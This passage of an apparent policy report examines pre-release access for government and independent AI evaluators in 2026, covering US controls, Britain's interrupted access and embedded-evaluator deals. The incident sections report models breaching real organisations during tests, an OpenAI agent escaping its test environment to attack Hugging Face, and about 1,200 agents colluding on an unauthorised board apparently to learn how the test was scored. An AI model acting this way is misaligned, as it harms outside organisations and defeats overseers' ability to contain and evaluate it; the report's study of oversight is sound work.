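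- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It would help develop a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

The promise of early access sets no minimum number of days and does not make clear who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. It also partly describes existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with the government on such tests for almost two years. The commitments to supply staff and computing power are more specific and would help an institute with such a small budget.

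These promises were probably part of the settlement, although Anthropic did not say that the government had demanded them in return for lifting the controls. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols for security assessments.

### How voluntary early access was

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

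OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. A wider release followed in July. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month. This closely resembles the sequence in the executive order, with the government first, selected partners next and the public last, although officials had not yet finished the framework. However, the previews included meetings between Sam Altman and the White House, so it is unclear how much of that month government testers spent using the model.

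OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). It acknowledged that it had acted at the government's request, but wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials (OpenAI). Axios reported that the government had approved the partners, which means it could also have vetoed them. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, which suggests that its choice was not completely free.

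There is also good evidence that developers could refuse. Meta had no agreement with the US institute in June and released a new model in July, apparently without any penalty. The executive order did not change developers' ability to refuse, and the export controls on Anthropic relied on other legal powers. The administration could therefore correctly say that it had created no licensing system for AI models.

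But a developer's freedom to refuse depended on how capable its model was. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, and that weaker models were not a national security threat. Someone familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Lutnick's wording supports that description. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

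Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cooperate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that investors would have worried about a company whose main product the government could switch off. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale and had just seen its closest rival lose a product within days of launch. The law did not require these companies to give early access, but refusing was risky. The White House relied on a request again in September, when it put British access in doubt.

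A licensing law might have given developers more protection, because they would have known the standard in advance and could have challenged a decision in court. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

### The unpublished framework of August

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a set of voluntary tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*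 reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not apply to the rest of the framework. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish how long it holds a model, how it protects the developer's property and which companies take part. Liu complained in October that there were still no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get some of the most capable models before their competitors.

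The secrecy also makes it hard to confirm Pardesi and Dey's report that open-weight models are exempt. The executive order contains no such exemption, since it defines covered models by their cyber abilities alone. If the report is right, a developer could publish the weights of a model above the threshold without review.

No public statement shows which models, if any, have gone through the process. In September, OpenAI and Google both gave their new models to selected customers first, which would fit the order's sequence. But Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed, so a staged release is weak evidence that a developer used the framework.

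### The US institute in late 2026

The institute had three heads in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become director in April. The administration forced him out four days later. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

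The institute had also stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give more money and support to the institute, which tests OpenAI's models.

This silence means the public must rely on developers even for the government's own findings. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic wrote that the institute's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is striking because the same government had just forced the model offline, but the report of it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. The institute's detailed reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had included scores that let readers check such claims.

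Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this could bring the institute more influence and money. Critics feared that the White House would change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but such interference would be hard to detect while the institute publishes nothing.

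It was also unclear what the administration wanted the institute to do. In September Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord but did not explain how the government would monitor them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing would have if the largest companies set up internal evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators.

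In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The group has no legal authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to report on subjects including standards for advanced models, so its report is due in early 2027. Its charter reportedly also proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Such a duty would give officials more information about incidents but would not require developers to let anyone test a model before release.

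## The weeks in 2026 when Britain lost early access

In the spring of 2026 Britain had unusually good access to unreleased American models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In September Anthropic released a later model in the same series without giving the institute early access.

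### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September but did not offer it to the general public. Users had to qualify through either a programme for people who defend computer systems or one for life scientists. Anthropic said it had developed the programme for life scientists with the US government.

Anthropic's launch post said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Financial Times reported the following week that the UK institute had not received the model. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Business Standard, that Anthropic did not explain why. The company had kept the model from every foreign organisation, so a quarrel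 with the institute is an unlikely reason.

In response, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. Astra's release began on Thursday 3 September, so if the spokesperson was precise, at least some of the testing took place between Monday and Wednesday of that week. Two American companies therefore treated Britain differently within days of each other. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level on its scale, so the danger of the models doesn't explain the difference.

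### What the institute's director told Parliament

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the missing model in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. Byrne had already complained on 7 September that the institute left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) demanded a reply by 15 September but did not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete's letter may have been that reply.

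De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute spoke every day to its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes these passages. De Zoete also said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra.

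According to Mint, de Zoete argued that these relationships let the institute test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". On this view, the institute can follow the general level of danger without seeing every model. That is reasonable for abilities such as hacking, where rival companies often reach a similar level within months. The argument is weaker for safeguards and for a model's tendency to deceive. These depend on how each company trains its own model, so a test of Astra could not have revealed a flaw in Mythos 5.1's safeguards.

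### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Axios reported that the same office was one of two that asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

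The official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". The aim was to review each model and secure American systems before partners received the model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the British government publicly played down its importance.

There is no sign that the request had legal force, but refusing it could have angered an administration that had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's story, describes this as a difficult choice for companies that had long given the institute early access. Anthropic declined to comment on the story, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

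The date of the office's request is not public, so its connection with Mythos 5.1 is uncertain. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Mint reports only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government would fit either a request made by 1 September or a decision Anthropic made without being asked, out of caution after the June export controls.

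The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to check. The institute tested Astra before its release, which fits the policy only if American testers had already finished testing it or had agreed to the British test. The policy might be part of the unpublished framework that the White House completed in August. In early September, prominent organisations on the left and right jointly asked the administration to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

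### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol

On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro presented these as the models the White House wanted withheld, but wrote only that the companies "could" withhold them and that the move would be a second blow to the institute "if confirmed". Neither company had replied to ITPro's questions before it published.

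No one has publicly confirmed that the institute tested Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol before launch, or that either company refused to let it. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model Britain is confirmed to have gone without in these weeks. Once the other models were on sale, the institute could presumably have used them like any customer, but only the developers could have supplied versions with reduced safeguards.

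### The return of access in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher, who relays the report, writes that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change. Accounts of the September request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so either the restriction was wider than Politico reported or the October arrangement did more than reverse it.

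Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit, he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. But he spoke of working to "retain" access, which avoids saying that Britain had lost it. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss.

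When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test "the latest generation of models". He did not say this about later generations, and in the same answer he warned about relying on someone else's technology.

Neither government appears to have published the terms. NDTV Profit describes the change as the reversal of a policy that required White House approval before companies shared their models. But the administration may only have finished reviewing the current models and cleared them for sharing, in which case Britain would have to wait again for the next models. The institute probably tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, which suggests that access continued for at least a month. Narayan named no Anthropic model, and it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

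Articles often say that Britain lost access for 17 days, as do Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This is the time between Politico's report of the request on 24 September and The Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September gives 40 days to The Telegraph's report, or 41 to Narayan's announcement. The actual length of the interruption is unknown, because the dates of the request and of the decision to reverse it are not public. The length may also have differed between developers.

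### Whether Washington was protecting its systems or its industry

The security explanation has some support. Models such as Mythos and Astra can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and American agencies would want to repair their own systems before more people learned of them. The sequence of access also resembles the one in the June executive order, which puts the US government first. The risk was also real, since Australian officials disclosed the day before Politico's story that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

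It is less clear how keeping a model from British testers would have protected American systems. The UK institute works with British intelligence services, and its earlier warnings about Mythos Preview were useful to defenders in any country. If the request covered Opus 5.5, it would have kept an allied government from testing a model that customers could already use until American tests were complete. The administration could reply that testers often receive versions without safeguards, which are more dangerous than the product on sale. That is a good reason to control how testers store and use a model, but a weaker reason to make an ally wait.

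Making the British institute wait may also hurt Washington. The rule leaves the first review to a smaller, less well-funded civilian team, though the National Security Agency can add its own expertise.

British officials suspected protectionism before the request became public. They told the Financial Times that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. The June export controls made that prospect more believable. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested the controls might be the start of a broader effort to treat AI development as a national security matter.

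The politics of that week also fit this reading. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York to promote the UK institute as a leader in AI safety, and he met President Trump on 22 September. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The request became public two days after the meeting. The official's first reason, that the developers were American companies, was also more about nationality than security.

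But protectionism usually shields domestic firms from foreign competitors, and the UK institute does not sell AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from losing a well-funded tester that examined their safeguards for free. Anthropic had also said from the start that it wanted to extend access to international partners, and the administration relented within weeks. The security explanation therefore fits the evidence somewhat better, if it means that the US government wanted access first and wanted to decide when its allies would get it. Britain's position is weak under either explanation, because the US government can interrupt British access with an informal request.

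### Proposals for a legal right of access

The export controls on Anthropic had already led some MPs to warn against relying on allies for technology critical to growth and national security, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. After September, the debate turned to whether Britain should have a legal right to test models.

In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that did not comply. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament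 would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October.

As Smith describes it, the clause might not have given Britain access before release, because an energy company normally starts using a model only once it is on sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that giving the institute the power to compel access would still take legislation.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, published its report on AI safety the following day. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament to close the gaps it found, including the one on model access. It also recommends a new regulator that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety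 and Security*.

The UK institute would remain separate from the regulator and supply it with technical evidence. Developers could then probably keep discussing weaknesses with the institute's researchers without dealing directly with the body that could ban their products. They might still hold back if they expected the institute to pass everything on.

A right of access would have helped most in a case like September's. A company facing an informal request from the White House could have replied that British law required it to submit the model. The right would have helped much less in June, when the US government threatened penalties for giving foreigners access. A developer facing conflicting laws would probably obey its own government and delay its British launch. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

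Smith mainly objects that regulation would make Britain wait longer for new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU's higher figure gives her argument some support. But Britain had no law specifically for frontier models, so its delays must have had other causes, and the figures do not show how much delay a testing requirement would add.

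Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and study ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. They also warn against spreading the institute's technical staff too thinly. The work they propose would remain useful if Washington cut off access again, but ministers could not use it to find out, before release, what the next American model could do.

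In late November Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. One of the compact's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also offered other countries the institute's help with testing and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street.

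Burnham asked the developers to cooperate but did not announce a legal duty to provide models. The Associated Press reported that he hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027. Trump has rejected international guardrails, so American support is doubtful. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports another suggestion from the journalist Tom Ough that Britain build on open-weight models and greatly expand its data centres. That could make the country less dependent on American companies over several years, but the institute would still need their permission to test closed models before release.

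## Outside evaluators after the test breaches of summer 2026

In the autumn of 2026, while Britain was trying to recover its early access, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators much deeper access than before. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In some of those tests, the models could reach the internet because the evaluator had made a mistake.

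### The misconfigured tests

The outside evaluator Irregular tests a model's hacking skills in a simulated environment that should have no connection to the outside world. In several tests, configuration errors left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

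Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Reuters reported that The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular said this was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not broken out of a sealed environment. Irregular is writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

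According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this explanation. The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. However, a model told to hack a simulated network may not realise that it has left the simulation, so the breaches alone are weak evidence of bad intentions.

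Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training, for several weeks in all, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The halt was a reasonable precaution, but it probably covered much of August. Mythos 5.1 was released on 1 September, so outsiders may have had less time to test the model's cyber abilities.

These incidents all happened in tests, before any customer was involved, which weakens the idea that a model becomes dangerous only once it is released. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, had argued in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some evaluators wanted to test models during training instead of just before launch.

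### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's incident had a different cause. During a cybersecurity test, one of its agents found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate.

Outside evaluators received internal records of a failure, which they rarely get. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Evaluators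 could not have learned this by querying a finished model.

The three investigators at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read every message and file in that time, each would have had to get through nearly 4,000 a day. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

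Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also said there were no good methods yet for understanding what many AI agents do when they work together. The main findings may well be right, but the team could not check the whole record by hand and presumably had to trust OpenAI to provide complete records.

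METR took no payment for the investigation, in keeping with its usual policy, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

### What Anthropic promised and delivered

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

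Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own reports, even at hundreds of pages, were not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled out this passage. Sam Altman replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

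On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's role is to test models and safeguards and to assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for Accenture's contribution directly.

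The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, came closer to the pledge. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share details when they matter enough. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

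METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. This is a real change from March, when Anthropic could veto METR's whole review of the company's risk report on Opus 4.6.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

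Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish on similar terms. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had tested GPT-5.5, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

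In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a frontier AI law with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. Such a law would bind companies that had not volunteered and make it harder for Anthropic to abandon its own pledge.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the company dismissed them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

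Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this description and said it was still committed to embedded evaluators and was finalising contracts with them.

The two explanations do not necessarily conflict. If the employees gave evaluators information without permission, OpenAI could call it a breach of its rules, while the employees could call it ordinary cooperation with an investigation. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared. But fair or not, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, because an employee who is unsure of the rules has a good reason to avoid doing so.

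### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their work concerns how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally, rather than conventional testing of finished models before release.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
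| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research group | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

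OpenAI gives these evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, "including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. OpenAI admitted that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

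Apollo's terms are the best documented, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

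Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. An evaluator with access to Slack could see what employees discuss with one another, including problems nobody has thought to report.

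Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to work more closely with them. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

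OpenAI's programme goes well beyond the access it gave METR for GPT-5. But its outside evaluators cannot use the company's messaging service, or talk to most employees without permission, so they do not have ordinary employee access. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. Altman's promise is therefore still unfulfilled. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic has not delivered full employee-like access either. METR's access at Anthropic is much closer to it, though.

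### The auditor clause in the White House accord

OpenAI presented its programme partly as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump unveiled on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed it and agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

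The clause mattered most for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. But it did not define the evaluator's access, payment or right to publish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company could ignore it without breaking any law.

On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA (2026).

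These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But they do not tie the auditor's work to a release, so a company could hire an auditor that never sees a model before the public does. An auditor might also check only whether the company follows its written procedures, without testing any model. The word "hiring" in the December statement fits a paid consultancy better than METR, which refuses payment.

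### Whether evaluators can be independent

Both companies choose their own evaluators and can presumably decline to renew an arrangement. OpenAI can approve individual members of some evaluation teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody asks it to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor would have to wonder after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

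Financial auditing gives some evidence for this worry. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite research showing that auditors who depend on their clients systematically lean towards management's view. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later.

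On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on minimum standards. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that the evaluator should not do other significant business with those companies or accept rewards that depend on its findings. Accenture could meet the last condition while Anthropic pays it, as long as the payment does not depend on what Accenture finds. Whether it meets the condition on other business depends on what else the two companies do together, and their joint investment is large enough to raise that question.

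There is a similar doubt about Goodfire's independence. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal counts in its favour, but Goodfire is not a disinterested judge, because it might receive another offer.

METR tries to stay independent by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. It can afford this because of its donors. In August it announced about $71 million in donor commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. David Sacks and other critics have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Refusing payment does not settle every doubt, especially because the field is small and many of the experts know one another.

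Smaller evaluators may find it harder to refuse money from the developers whose models they test. Axios described a tester who wanted to find out whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw would have cost the tester $50,000 to $100,000. A donor might pay, but the developer being tested is the most obvious source of money.

The best reply to the objection is that publication rights can matter more than who pays. If METR can report what it finds and publicly object to redactions, Anthropic can't easily hide a bad result. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but people would notice and ask why. This protection is much weaker for SecureBio, which needs approval to publish, and for Transluce, which cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

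Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners. Anthropic agrees that the present funding is unsatisfactory and wants pooled or government funding in the long term. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggested that independent evaluation could also make catastrophic AI risks insurable. Insurers would then have their own reason to demand accurate results, since they would pay for accidents.

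Some governments have begun to require outside checks. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will, from 2028, require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The companies would still select and pay their auditors.

The policy group Fathom wants governments to license the evaluators. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that without public oversight evaluators will start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. California adopted a framework for licensed evaluators in September, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains a similar provision. Licensing would let a government remove an evaluator that was too lenient, though a developer could presumably still choose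 the most lenient of those with a licence.

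## How the developers compare, and why they granted access when they did

The table covers the public record up to early December 2026. For each tester, it lists the first model the tester could access before public release and the month of that release. "Unknown" means no public statement or press report settles the question, and does not imply a refusal.

| Developer | UK institute | US institute | METR | Apollo | Shortest and longest known window | Greatest known depth | Results published |
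|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-preview, September 2024 | One week (GPT-4.5) to about three months (GPT-5's safeguards) | Checkpoints, source code and training data, from November 2026 | Yes, by testers and OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | An early Claude, probably 2023 | Claude Opus 4 (early checkpoint), May 2025 | Unknown | Close to that of its own risk teams, from October 2026 | Yes, by testers and Anthropic |
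| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 (reported only) | Unknown; agreement in May 2026 | Unknown | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Shortest unknown; longest two to three weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Queries with safety filters off | Mostly in Google's summaries |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Unknown | Reduced-safeguard version | Partly, by testers and Meta |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown; agreement in May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
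| Microsoft | Unknown; agreement in May 2026 | Unknown; agreement in May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

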